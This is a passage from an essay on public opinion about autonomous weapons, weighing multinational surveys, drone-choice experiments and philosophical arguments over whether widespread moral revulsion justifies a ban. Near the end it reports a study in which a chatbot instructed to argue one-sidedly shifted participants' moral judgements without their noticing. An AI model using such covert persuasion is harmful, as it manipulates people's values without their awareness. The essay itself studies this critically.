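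The table shows the average ratings and lists the countries in order of their support for the last of these uses. The final column shows average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with a statement that machines must never decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control.

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air-strike targets | Attack options | Destroys enemy unaided | Machines should never decide |
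|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
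| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country people liked the fully autonomous system least, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain. (The paper incorrectly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) The same respondents agreed overwhelmingly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Spaniards, for instance, gave that statement an average of 6.09, but gave 4.87 to a machine that destroys enemy units by itself.

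These answers probably are contradictory for some respondents, because it is easy to agree with a sentence containing the word "never" and then make an exception in a particular case. But others could hold both views consistently. The question described a defence system, and "enemy units" might be tanks or incoming drones with nobody inside. A respondent might also think that the officer who switched the system on had exercised human control. The researchers acknowledge that a question about an offensive weapon would probably have met more opposition from people who object on principle.

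The averages also leave out some of the most doubtful people. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they were unable to judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Older people, women, people with less education and people with stronger principled opposition were more likely not to rate any of the uses. The researchers filled these gaps with statistical estimates when they analysed what predicts support, but the averages in the table include only the answers people gave, so they may make the public look somewhat more accepting than it is. An average also doesn't show whether a majority accepts a use. British ratings of the autonomous system averaged 3.89 but varied widely, with many people firmly rejecting it and many accepting it.

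Whether most people object depends on what counts as objecting. Large majorities endorse the principle that a human should control decisions to kill, and in 2018 most people in most of the countries Ipsos polled opposed autonomous weapons in general. But the evidence that most people would reject a specific autonomous weapon with a defensive purpose is weak. The 2018 and 2026 figures also don't show that public opposition has declined, because the two surveys used different questions about different weapons.

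### Why the principle predicts so little

*Beyond Killer Robots* also tested which attitudes predicted support for military AI, measured as the average of each person's six ratings. The best predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy grow or helping governments handle crises. A person one standard deviation above the mean on this belief, a fairly large difference, rated military AI 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale. Readiness to use military force came next, at 0.23. The figure for principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

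This result, which might discourage campaigners, follows largely from what the researchers asked. They measured principled opposition with the statement in the table's last column and two others: that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Only one of the six uses is an autonomous weapon that kills. A person who accepts all three statements has no reason to object to software that studies satellite pictures or recommends a safe way out of a battle. She may even welcome it, since a human still decides what to do with the advice. Her low rating for the lethal weapon counts for only a sixth of her average rating.

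The expected pattern appeared when the researchers separated the uses. Principled opponents were slightly more favourable than other people to the three non-lethal uses (by 0.04 of a point for each standard deviation) and less favourable to the three lethal ones (by 0.08). These differences partly cancel out in the average. For the fully autonomous system alone, the figure was −0.17, several times larger than for all six uses together. Principled opponents therefore have a fairly specific objection to lethal uses, especially the fully autonomous system, and are not hostile to armies using AI in general. Citing them against AI that analyses intelligence or plans routes misreads their views.

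Even for the autonomous system, belief in the benefits of AI mattered about four times as much as the principle (0.74). Perhaps people who think AI works well in general expect a weapon that uses it to work well too. If so, many respondents were rating the machine's likely performance even though they weren't asked about it. A survey taken at one moment can't establish this, because it shows which attitudes go together but not which causes which.

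*Adopting AI* (2023) used American surveys from 2018 and 2020 to compare attitudes to autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. People who were familiar with AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. The two studies do not conflict, because being familiar with AI is different from believing that it is beneficial. But this result suggests that the public won't necessarily become comfortable with autonomous weapons as it learns more about AI.

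*Beyond Killer Robots* also found, more surprisingly, that people who worried more about the risks of AI were more supportive of its military uses, including the autonomous system. The researchers suggest that these people may think rivals will build such weapons anyway and that their own country needs them too. *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans to find out whether a sense of external threat drives support for autonomous weapons, and also asked about international cooperation to reduce the risks. People's reasons for supporting the weapons matter for diplomacy, because someone who wants them only because an enemy will have them could consistently support a treaty that binds the enemy too.

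### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion?* provides the best evidence on whether people still object when the AI performs better. In June 2022, 999 American adults read about a United Nations force fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander must choose between two drones. A human pilot remotely controls one and decides what to hit. The other selects its own target after someone activates it. Both options are drone strikes and neither endangers a pilot, so a preference between them can't be explained by a dislike of war or drones, or by concern for a pilot's safety.

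The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. One group read no comparison of the drones. Others read that data from earlier operations showed the two drones were equally risky, or that the human-piloted drone was modestly or much more likely to hit civilians. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

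With no information about relative risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that the risks were equal, and rose by a further factor of about ten when they read that the human-piloted drone was modestly riskier. Starting from 7%, these odds ratios imply that roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60% when it was modestly safer. Making it much safer added little more, and not a statistically significant amount. About a third of respondents still preferred the human pilot.

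No group in these studies comes closer to outcome parity than the equal-risk group, in which almost nine people in ten wanted a human to choose the target. This is strong evidence that most Americans care who decides, apart from any difference in results. It is weaker evidence that they would forbid the machine, because choosing the human pilot added no risk. Similarly, a passenger who would prefer a human driver, other things being equal, doesn't necessarily want to ban driverless cars. Most people gave up their preference for the human pilot when it meant a higher risk of killing civilians.

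The people who preferred the human pilot even then are harder to interpret. Some presumably believe that machines must not choose whom to kill, whatever the results. Others may not have believed the figures. A separate group of 300 Americans, who read the scenario without any figures, put the risk of hitting the wrong people at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. People who start with that assumption may not give it up after reading a sentence about earlier operations. But disbelief can't fully explain the preference, because even those in the separate group who thought the risks were about equal tended to choose the human pilot.

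In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, most of the people who chose the human pilot without being given any information on risk gave reasons about accuracy, such as that a real person could better tell innocent civilians from the "bad guys". Fewer gave reasons that better accuracy would not address. One wrote that if the drone is killing people "it needs to be done by human hands". Carpenter's respondents talked more about morality, but she had asked about the weapons in general, whereas *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked people to choose how to attack a camp in a village. Both sets of answers are probably sincere. People seem to have several objections, and the question influences which of them comes to mind.

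None of the scenarios involves a front-line drone killing a lawful target with nobody else nearby. The village setting always put civilians in some danger, and most respondents who explained their choice were thinking about that danger. Researchers could easily remove it by describing a trench that holds only enemy fighters and asking whether it matters if a person or a machine picks which one to shoot.

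### Responsibility and dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?* found little sign that worries about accountability drive the opposition. Reading that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made people no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the other respondents to choose it. People recognise the problem when a researcher raises it, but decide on other grounds. One sentence about accountable officers may also have been too little to reassure anybody.

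The evidence on dignity is mixed. A month after the experiment, 836 of the original respondents answered three more questions. They rated how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a prison system that planned to execute people with an autonomous machine, and rated whether this would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those who scored high across the three questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But part of this correlation arises because believing that only humans should kill humans already comes close to rejecting the drone. The correlation was also weaker when the autonomous drone was the safer one.

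When asked explicitly about dignity, 71% of the 1,037 people surveyed saw no difference between being killed by the autonomous drone and by the human-piloted one. But 41% thought death by computer program was less ethical. Ordinary people evidently have a moral objection to these weapons that they wouldn't describe in terms of dignity. This doesn't refute the dignity argument, but campaigners should not present poll results as popular support for it.

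### Moral conviction and weapon taboos

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, show that people can change their minds about autonomous weapons even when their objection is moral. They sort people's reasoning into four combinations, according to whether a person holds the view as a moral conviction and whether it concerns something inherent in the weapon or the outcomes of using it. A person who thinks it is always wrong for a machine to choose a victim has a moral conviction about the weapon itself. Someone who thinks the weapons are wrong because they will kill too many civilians has a moral conviction about outcomes. People without a moral conviction may simply find the machines unsettling, which is a view about the weapon itself, or doubt that they are worth the money, which is a view about outcomes.

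Horowitz and Maxey used two rounds of a large American election survey and found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on the protection of civilians. This fits the drone experiment. Many of the people who switched to the autonomous drone when it was safer may have been acting on the same conviction that had made them reject it, that an army should avoid killing innocent people. The finding also limits what we can conclude from polls such as the Ipsos one, because respondents who say the weapons cross a moral line haven't said whether they would still object if the machines stopped making mistakes.

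People can object to a type of weapon for reasons other than its results. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans in January 2023 to judge possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes. Each strike had a randomly assigned weapon, a 65% or 95% chance of success, and "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" deaths, also assigned at random. Thousands of comparisons let them estimate how much the weapon mattered when the chance of success and the level of deaths stayed the same.

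The type of weapon strongly affected approval of a strike. On a five-point scale, replacing conventional weapons with nuclear ones lowered approval by 0.91 of a point. Biological and chemical weapons lowered it by about three-quarters of a point, and cluster munitions by about a quarter. By comparison, going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57, and increasing the chance of success from 65% to 95% raised it by only 0.18. When choosing between a nuclear strike that was likely to work and a non-nuclear strike with worse odds, people chose the non-nuclear one 76% of the time.

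Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons, which they list as a subject for future research. Their result shows that the public can hold the kind of objection that campaigners attribute to it, but not that it holds this objection to autonomous weapons. People may not see autonomous weapons in the same way as nuclear or biological ones. The words "nuclear" and "biological" bring to mind burns, radiation and disease, so respondents may have imagined suffering that the phrase "some deaths" left out. An autonomous drone can kill with an ordinary bullet or explosive. Hiroshima and decades of protest have also helped make nuclear weapons repugnant. And the most popular weapons in the experiment were cyber weapons, which are new and operate at a great distance from the people they affect, so neither novelty nor distance seems to put Americans off.

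The experiments suggest that most Americans want a human to decide when the machine performs equally well, but that most will accept the machine if it spares civilians. A minority, perhaps around a third in the one experiment that measured it, still objects. Principled opposition has to persist even when the machine does better than a person, so only this minority could hold it, and some of its members may merely distrust the statistics.

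### Do people in different countries agree?

The American experiments are a better guide to a world public conscience if people elsewhere reason similarly, and a newer study suggests that in one respect they do. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This removes one reason for doubting the earlier experiments, which had mostly involved terrorists and so might have inflated support for the weapons.

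The nine-country survey found similar agreement on priorities. In every country, people preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous system least. Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, so two randomly chosen Germans are likely to disagree more than the average German and the average Italian do.

Levels of support differ more across countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive in the four-country experiment. In the nine-country survey, people in Taiwan and China rated the autonomous system highest, followed closely by Spaniards. The researchers warn that these comparisons are approximate, because people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently. The Chinese results are also hard to reconcile with the 2018 Ipsos poll, in which 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, almost exactly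 the average for all 26 countries. Opinion in China may have changed, or the answers may depend on whether the question mentions defence. Chinese respondents may also have been guarded about military matters.

Even in China, average agreement with the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 5.49 out of 7. The principle is therefore widely shared, at least among people who answer online surveys in these nine countries. But countries that agree on the principle can disagree about a particular weapon. On average, the British are slightly against the autonomous defence system, while the Taiwanese are comfortably in favour.

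### People whom the surveys have missed

This research covers mainly American opinion, partly because Americans are easy to survey and their country builds the weapons, but some studies cover other countries. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people in France, India, Japan and the United States about the stories they associate with these weapons. *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (Ipsos, 2024) describes a poll of 20,025 adults on six continents, with samples in India, South Africa and Turkey.

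The nine-country survey left out several countries important to the subject, including Russia, Israel, India, South Korea and Turkey. The 2018 Ipsos poll did include India, Israel and South Korea. Indians and Israelis were much less opposed to the weapons than the average. Having hostile neighbours does not seem enough to explain this, because South Korea has one too and about three-quarters of its respondents were opposed.

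Online panels leave out people without internet access and tend to miss the very old. This is a modest problem in richer countries, but in much of Africa and South Asia the panels can exclude most of the rural poor, so a result for "India" may describe a fairly educated and urban part of the population. South Africa is the only African country named in these studies, though African states have fought many of the world's recent wars.

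The most serious omission is people who live in war zones. *Beyond Killer Robots* acknowledges that it surveyed nobody in areas of active conflict, including Ukraine, and none of the other studies sampled Ukrainians, Sudanese or Palestinians in Gaza. People in war zones are hard to survey because fighting displaces them and cuts off their phones, and those who can be reached may be afraid to speak freely about armed groups nearby. But they are also the people autonomous weapons are most likely to kill or protect. They might be more hostile to the weapons than anyone else because they have lived under drones, or more willing to accept them if their own army was short of soldiers.

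The drone experiment shows how odd the omission is. In its scenario, a mistake would kill civilians in a Nigerian village, but all 999 people who chose between the drones were American.

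## Does widespread moral opposition give a reason to forbid something?

The surveys fall well short of showing that nearly everyone in the world is appalled at a machine choosing which enemy fighter to kill. Even if nearly everyone were, a government that wanted the front-line drone could reply that people have been appalled by many things, including some that were harmless.

People who think the opposition still matters may have different reasons. Widespread opposition could be evidence that an act is wrong, if so many people are unlikely to be mistaken. It could help make the act wrong, just as a gesture is an insult only because people take it as one. Or it could justify a law, because the citizens of a democracy are entitled to a say in what their army does. Each reason needs its own defence. A legislator might think that public revulsion proves nothing about right and wrong and still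 vote for a ban because her constituents want one.

### Revulsion as evidence

The best-known argument for treating revulsion as evidence comes from the cloning debate. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and polls soon found overwhelming opposition to cloning people. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the American bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argued that the public's revulsion was justified.

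Kass admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people have come to accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in the most serious cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. Few people could give a reason against incest between a father and his consenting adult daughter as strong as their horror at it. Someone who objects only because inbreeding causes genetic disease seems to have missed something, since that objection would not apply to a couple who could not conceive. Kass concluded that widespread repugnance is prima facie evidence of a violation, so anyone who wants to dismiss it bears the burden of argument.

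On this view, an army that wanted the drone would have to explain why the public was wrong. Showing that the drone rarely makes mistakes would not be enough, just as a clean genetic test would not make incest acceptable.

But people have felt the same horror at things that hurt nobody. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. In *The Enforcement of Morals*, the English judge Patrick Devlin (1959) referred to "a general abhorrence of homosexuality" as a plain fact, at a time when English courts still sent men to prison for homosexual acts. Reformers might have waited a long time if they had first had to prove this abhorrence baseless, because many who felt it gave no reason that anyone could refute. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, one of Kass's critics, has argued that disgust is especially unreliable because people often turn it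 on groups they regard as dirty or inferior.

ISI's *Leon Kass a Life Changing Teacher* quotes Kass as accepting that repugnance sometimes misleads, which is why he tries to give reasons that distinguish it from prejudice. He compares repugnance to pain, a warning that deserves attention. The comparison is good, but it makes his position more modest. A doctor takes pain seriously and looks for an injury, but sometimes there isn't one. Kass did offer reasons against cloning, such as that it would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. Opponents of the drone would also have to give reasons, and if those were good, their revulsion would add little.

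Revulsion is weaker evidence that something is wrong if people often feel it toward harmless things too. Suppose people recoil from 90% of the new technologies that are wrong and 60% of the harmless ones. Someone who thought a new technology was equally likely to be wrong or harmless should, after learning that people recoil from it, be 60% confident that it is wrong, which is hardly enough to justify a ban. The number of people who recoil matters less than it seems to, because millions of them may have got the feeling from the same films.

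In one respect, the drone is a better case for Kass than interracial marriage or homosexuality. People who abhorred those were recoiling from other people, often ones they already looked down on. Contempt for a minority can't explain unease about a machine, but unfamiliarity could. In vitro fertilisation repelled many people before the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, and most of them stopped minding once they saw healthy children. Revulsion is a reason to examine the drone carefully before using it, but not much more.

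### Is killing by machine an insult?

Whether an act is disrespectful often depends on what other people think of it, though whether it harms someone usually doesn't. Sparrow's 2016 paper *Robots and Respect* bases an argument against autonomous weapons on this point. He set out his deliberative account of public conscience a year later.

He compares the weapons to the mutilation of enemy corpses. Mutilation cannot make the dead suffer, so it is wrong because it expresses contempt for the enemy's humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Burning a body honours the dead in some societies and desecrates them in others. But a soldier who burns an enemy's body, knowing that the dead man's people regard this as desecration, does wrong, even though the same act would be respectful elsewhere.

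Sparrow thinks that killing by machine is wrong in a similar way. He grants that a robot may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing, just as she would with a cruise missile. But her choice of tool also expresses an attitude toward the people she kills, and what it expresses depends partly on shared social understandings. He believes most people already feel that sending a robot to kill shows profound disrespect for the value of human life. If so, launching the robot is disrespectful whatever the officer privately feels.

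Sparrow's evidence for what most people feel is thin, since it comes mainly from Carpenter's survey, which covered only Americans. But if he is right about public feeling, his argument has an advantage for campaigners, because it doesn't depend on how well the weapons perform. Critics of a ban say nobody can judge these weapons before seeing them in action. Sparrow replies that the objection is to using them at all, whatever their effects.

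The argument is also fragile, as Sparrow acknowledges. He calls the case against the weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", though still strong enough to justify a treaty. In a note he accepts that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to the weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. An army could therefore remove the objection by ignoring it for long enough, but it seems wrong that an insult should stop being one because a state has repeated it until nobody reacts.

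It is also unclear whose conventions matter. In the case of the burned body, the conventions are those of the dead man's own people. If the fighter at the front belonged to an army that had used such drones for years, he could hardly take one as an insult, even if the delegates in Geneva saw it as one.

The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, deny any real moral difference between autonomous weapons and weapons armies already accept. An artillery crew often doesn't know whom it will kill either. They agree that public aversion to a technology counts against adopting it. But they think ethicists shouldn't let public opinion decide the matter when no sound moral distinction supports it, because much of what sways opinion has nothing to do with moral truth.

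In a 1987 article on how people judge risk, the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that a group of American women voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Dread and unfamiliarity contributed a lot to the difference. An autonomous weapon is both dreadful and unfamiliar, so people might well fear it more than its record justifies. This is a reason to ask what their moral objection rests on, though it doesn't show that the objection is mistaken.

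In a 2022 reply to both sides, the philosopher Richard Dean thought it too strict to respect only attitudes that have sound moral reasons behind them. He tested the idea on two imaginary requests. In one, a country at war asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because its people think it degrading to be killed by anyone else. In the other, the country asks its enemy not to use ammunition containing copper, because its religion teaches that copper contaminates the soul.

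Dean thinks the racist request carries no weight. But he thinks the enemy has some moral reason to use copper-free ammunition if it is available and works just as well, even though the belief about copper is a superstition. An attitude can therefore deserve some respect even if it isn't based on good reasons.

Dean attributes the difference to the racist ideals behind one of the requests, but it may be simpler to look at what granting each request would involve. An army that accepted the racist condition would insult its own black and Asian soldiers by telling them they were unfit to fight this enemy. Supplying copper-free ammunition would insult nobody, and neither would requiring that a person, rather than a machine, choose the target. If this is right, campaigners don't have to prove that the public's revulsion is well founded before it gives some reason for a ban.

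Widespread moral opposition may not count for much, however. Dean says respect for conventions matters because it is one way of showing respect for persons, which many philosophers regard as the foundation of morality. Other duties with the same foundation, such as saving lives, often outweigh the duty to respect conventions. In a society that forbids touching strangers with the left hand, a rescuer should still use both hands to pull a woman out of a burning car. If ammunition containing copper would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, Dean thinks the army may use it.

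Dean may underestimate some conventions. An army may not mutilate corpses even if doing so would frighten the enemy into surrendering a week earlier, and few people would want to relax that rule. The rule may be strict partly because soldiers who mutilate the dead usually mean to degrade them, whereas an officer who launches a drone usually just wants to win. But intent can't fully explain it, since an army that filled potholes with enemy bodies would show gross disrespect even if it only wanted to repair a road. A convention can evidently support a strict rule when nearly everyone shares it and has for a long time. Revulsion at autonomous weapons is much newer, and it is less clear how many people share it.

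Even a weak reason can settle a question when no reason opposes it. Outcome parity is close to Dean's assumption that the copper-free ammunition works just as well. If a remotely piloted drone could have killed the same fighter just as reliably, the disrespect of using the autonomous one would be reason enough to choose the piloted one. In practice the alternatives are often unequal, because jamming can stop a piloted drone. A treaty would make this less of a problem if both sides joined, because each would give up the same advantage.

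### May a majority enforce its morals?

Lawmakers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree. The classic debate about whether moral disapproval can justify a law began in 1957, when a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private sex between consenting men. The committee argued that a realm of private morality must remain "not the law's business".

Devlin disagreed with this principle. He thought that shared ideas about good and evil hold a society together just as government does, so a society may use the law to protect its morality for the same reason that it punishes treason. He argued that English law already did this. A man who kills someone at the victim's request is no danger to anybody else, but the law treats him as a murderer because he has violated the principle that human life is sacred.

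Devlin wanted legislators to identify society's morality by the standard of "the man in the jury box", not by counting how many people held each view. A moral judgement met this standard if any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree on it unanimously after discussing it. They didn't need a theory to support it. Devlin thought such judgements were largely a matter of feeling, and that disgust, if deeply felt and not manufactured, was a good sign that a practice was reaching the limits of what society would tolerate.

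H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, replied in a 1959 article and in his 1963 book *Law, Liberty and Morality*. He saw no evidence that societies fall apart when people depart from conventional sexual morality, and compared the claim to the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant that a society simply is its shared morality, then every change in morals would replace one society with another, and it is hard to see why anyone should go to prison to prevent that. Hart also had another explanation for why consent is no defence to murder. He argued that the law sometimes protects people from their own choices.

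Hart's deeper objection was to what he called moral populism. He accepted that the majority should hold political power in a democracy, but denied that whatever it does with that power is therefore right. He thought a legislator should ask whether popular indignation comes from ignorance or superstition before turning it into criminal law. Specialists disagree about who won the debate, although people often assume that Hart did. According to *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book thought that Devlin had the better argument.

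Campaigners against autonomous weapons can appeal to public opposition even if Devlin was wrong. He and Hart were arguing about what consenting adults do in private, and killing an enemy is neither private nor consensual. Hart worried about the law punishing people for how they lived, a concern that doesn't apply to an army. A parliament that forbids its own forces to use a weapon is restraining public servants who act in its citizens' name, and it can do that for much weaker reasons than it would need to imprison a citizen for his sex life. If most voters don't want a machine deciding whom their army kills, that is an ordinary reason for a law.

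This is probably the strongest way to use widespread opposition, but it has limits. A ban could lead to deaths if soldiers had to do what the drone would have done, and those soldiers may not share the majority's feelings. One country's voters also have no authority over another country's army.

Devlin's principles would give campaigners mixed support. In the drone experiment, about a third of Americans wanted the human pilot even when the machine was safer, and twelve people drawn from that sample would almost certainly start out divided. Devlin also thought it "not nearly enough" that a majority dislikes a practice. He wanted the law to be slow to act on new moral questions, because the indignation may fade by the next generation and laws are harder to change than feelings. That advice counts against banning a weapon before armies have used it much. But he was thinking of criminal laws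 that restrict individuals, where waiting does little harm. Waiting is riskier with a weapon that armies may come to depend on.

### Dworkin's test

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin joined the debate in 1966. He agreed with Devlin that a community's morality should count when it makes laws, but he thought Devlin had misunderstood what that morality is. In Dworkin's view, a widely held feeling is a moral position only if the person who has it can give some reason for it, and certain kinds of reason do not qualify.

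He excluded prejudice, such as the belief that some group of people is inferior. He also excluded personal aversion. A man who says only that homosexuals make him sick has reported an emotion, and a moral position is supposed to justify an emotion. A factual belief doesn't qualify if it is so implausible that the speaker would never accept such poor evidence on another subject. Repeating what other people think doesn't qualify either. The speaker must also apply his principle consistently. A man who condemns all sex that cannot lead to children, but sees nothing wrong with his own use of contraception, doesn't hold that principle.

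Here is how the test would apply to some typical objections to machine killing.

| Objection | Result of Dworkin's test | Does it apply to the front-line drone? |
|---|---|---|
| "It's creepy." | Fails as an aversion, unless the speaker can say what is wrong with it | Not by itself |
| "People like that can't be trusted with these weapons." | Fails as prejudice if it rests on contempt for a group | No |
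| "The Pope is against it." | Fails as a borrowed opinion, unless the speaker can also give a reason | Depends on the reason |
| "Robots will turn on us." | Passes only if the speaker has reasonable evidence | No, because the drone did what its users wanted |
| "It will kill civilians." | Passes | No, because outcome parity removes this worry |
| "Nothing should decide to kill a person unless it can understand what death is." | Passes if the speaker applies it consistently, for example to landmines | Yes |

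Dworkin wanted a legislator to examine the arguments people make in speeches, editorials and letters, not just poll how many are appalled, and to discount a consensus based on prejudice and aversion. Opposition to autonomous weapons would pass this test, because many opponents give proper moral reasons. But it might count for much less against the front-line drone, since many of those reasons concern civilians.

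Kass would say that Dworkin's test is too demanding. He used incest to argue that people can be right to condemn something without being able to explain why, but their horror would not count under Dworkin's test. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues described a brother and sister who sleep together once, secretly and with contraception, many people kept insisting that it was wrong after running out of reasons.

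A legislator could reasonably compromise here. Someone who tells a pollster that killer robots are creepy may be clumsily expressing the thought that a machine can't understand death, since most people never have to defend their moral views in public. The legislator shouldn't count the remark as an argument, but she shouldn't assume that there is no good reason behind it either. It is enough if somebody in the debate can give a good reason that the people who felt uneasy recognise as their own.

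### Conviction or a closed mind?

An objection that people drop as soon as they hear a counterargument is an unreliable basis for a treaty, but some opponents of AI are much firmer. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied attitudes to four uses of AI. For three of them (AI-generated art, AI companions and AI in law), most opponents disregarded the possible risks and benefits, so evidence about either would presumably not have changed their minds.

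They also found that a single underlying tendency to see AI in moral terms explained people's attitudes better than separate concerns about each use. They infer that people form the moral attitude first and find reasons for it afterwards. This is plausible, but a statistical model of which attitudes go together isn't enough to establish that order.

None of those three uses is a weapon, and the nine-country survey suggests that opposition to autonomous weapons does not come from the same general feeling. People who opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions were slightly more favourable than others to non-lethal military AI. If the same feeling did explain their opposition, the campaigners' case would be weaker, because a person who objects just as much to a machine painting a picture is not objecting because somebody dies.

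Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist whose laboratory ran the moralization study, tends to see such firmness as a fault. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he complained of people with strong opinions that "they sometimes refuse to interrogate". He also called the people who moralize AI a minority. This is consistent with the study, because even if most opponents of a use moralize it, they may be a small part of the public. In August he introduced her follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). By his account, she accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is.

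Ignoring risks and benefits is sometimes justified. An abolitionist in 1850 would not have changed his mind on learning that slavery made cotton cheaper, and he would have been right, because his objection had nothing to do with the price of cotton. Principled opposition to autonomous weapons has to be firm in the same way. If accuracy figures don't change an opponent's mind, a researcher can conclude that the objection isn't about accuracy, but can't tell whether the opponent has thought about it.

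Her response to facts that do bear on her objection would be more informative. Suppose she thinks that a human must decide who dies. She might learn that the commander had watched the trench for an hour and knew that everyone in it was a fighter, or that an artillery crew firing at the same trench would have known less about its victims than he did. A person with a considered conviction would have to explain why the drone was still worse, or change her view of the drone or the artillery. Someone with a closed mind would just repeat that machines must not kill. Both would look the same in a survey that asked only about risks and benefits.

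Other research suggests that moral judgements can be easy to change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each person read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work or a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In half of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the person's judgement, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other half, it discussed neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

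When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

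The changes lasted, but two weeks later people were still, on average, on the side of the scale where they began, whether lenient or strict. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a question again. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Thinking about a case for five minutes might also make people more moderate, whatever the chatbot says. This is harder to rule out because nobody discussed the case in the neutral conversations.

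The researchers also chose cases that people in a pilot study had found only moderately immoral, so that opinions could move in either direction. A conviction about who may decide to kill is probably harder to shift than an opinion about a pushy father who wants his son to become a pilot. But most people have thought very little about a drone that kills only lawful targets, so their opinion of it may also be relatively easy to shift.

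How much this instability matters depends on what public opposition is used for. If it is used as evidence of wrongdoing, instability is a serious problem, because a judgement that shifts after five minutes of one-sided argument probably wasn't very reliable. If the aim is to avoid insulting people, their present attitudes matter even if they may change later. For a law, instability matters more than in the second case but less than in the first. Parliaments can repeal laws, and a state can leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons with a year's notice, or later if it is at war when the year ends.

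A change of mind need not be a defect either, since on the deliberative account people should change their views when they hear better reasons. But the chatbot in the experiment had instructions to argue against whichever side the participant had taken, so its success is not evidence that its reasons were better. A government or an arms company could give a chatbot similar instructions about autonomous weapons and reach millions of people. A later poll would partly measure the campaign's success, and it would be very hard to tell whether the public's disgust, or lack of it, met Devlin's condition of not being manufactured.

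## Does a machine's decision to kill violate dignity when the killing is lawful?

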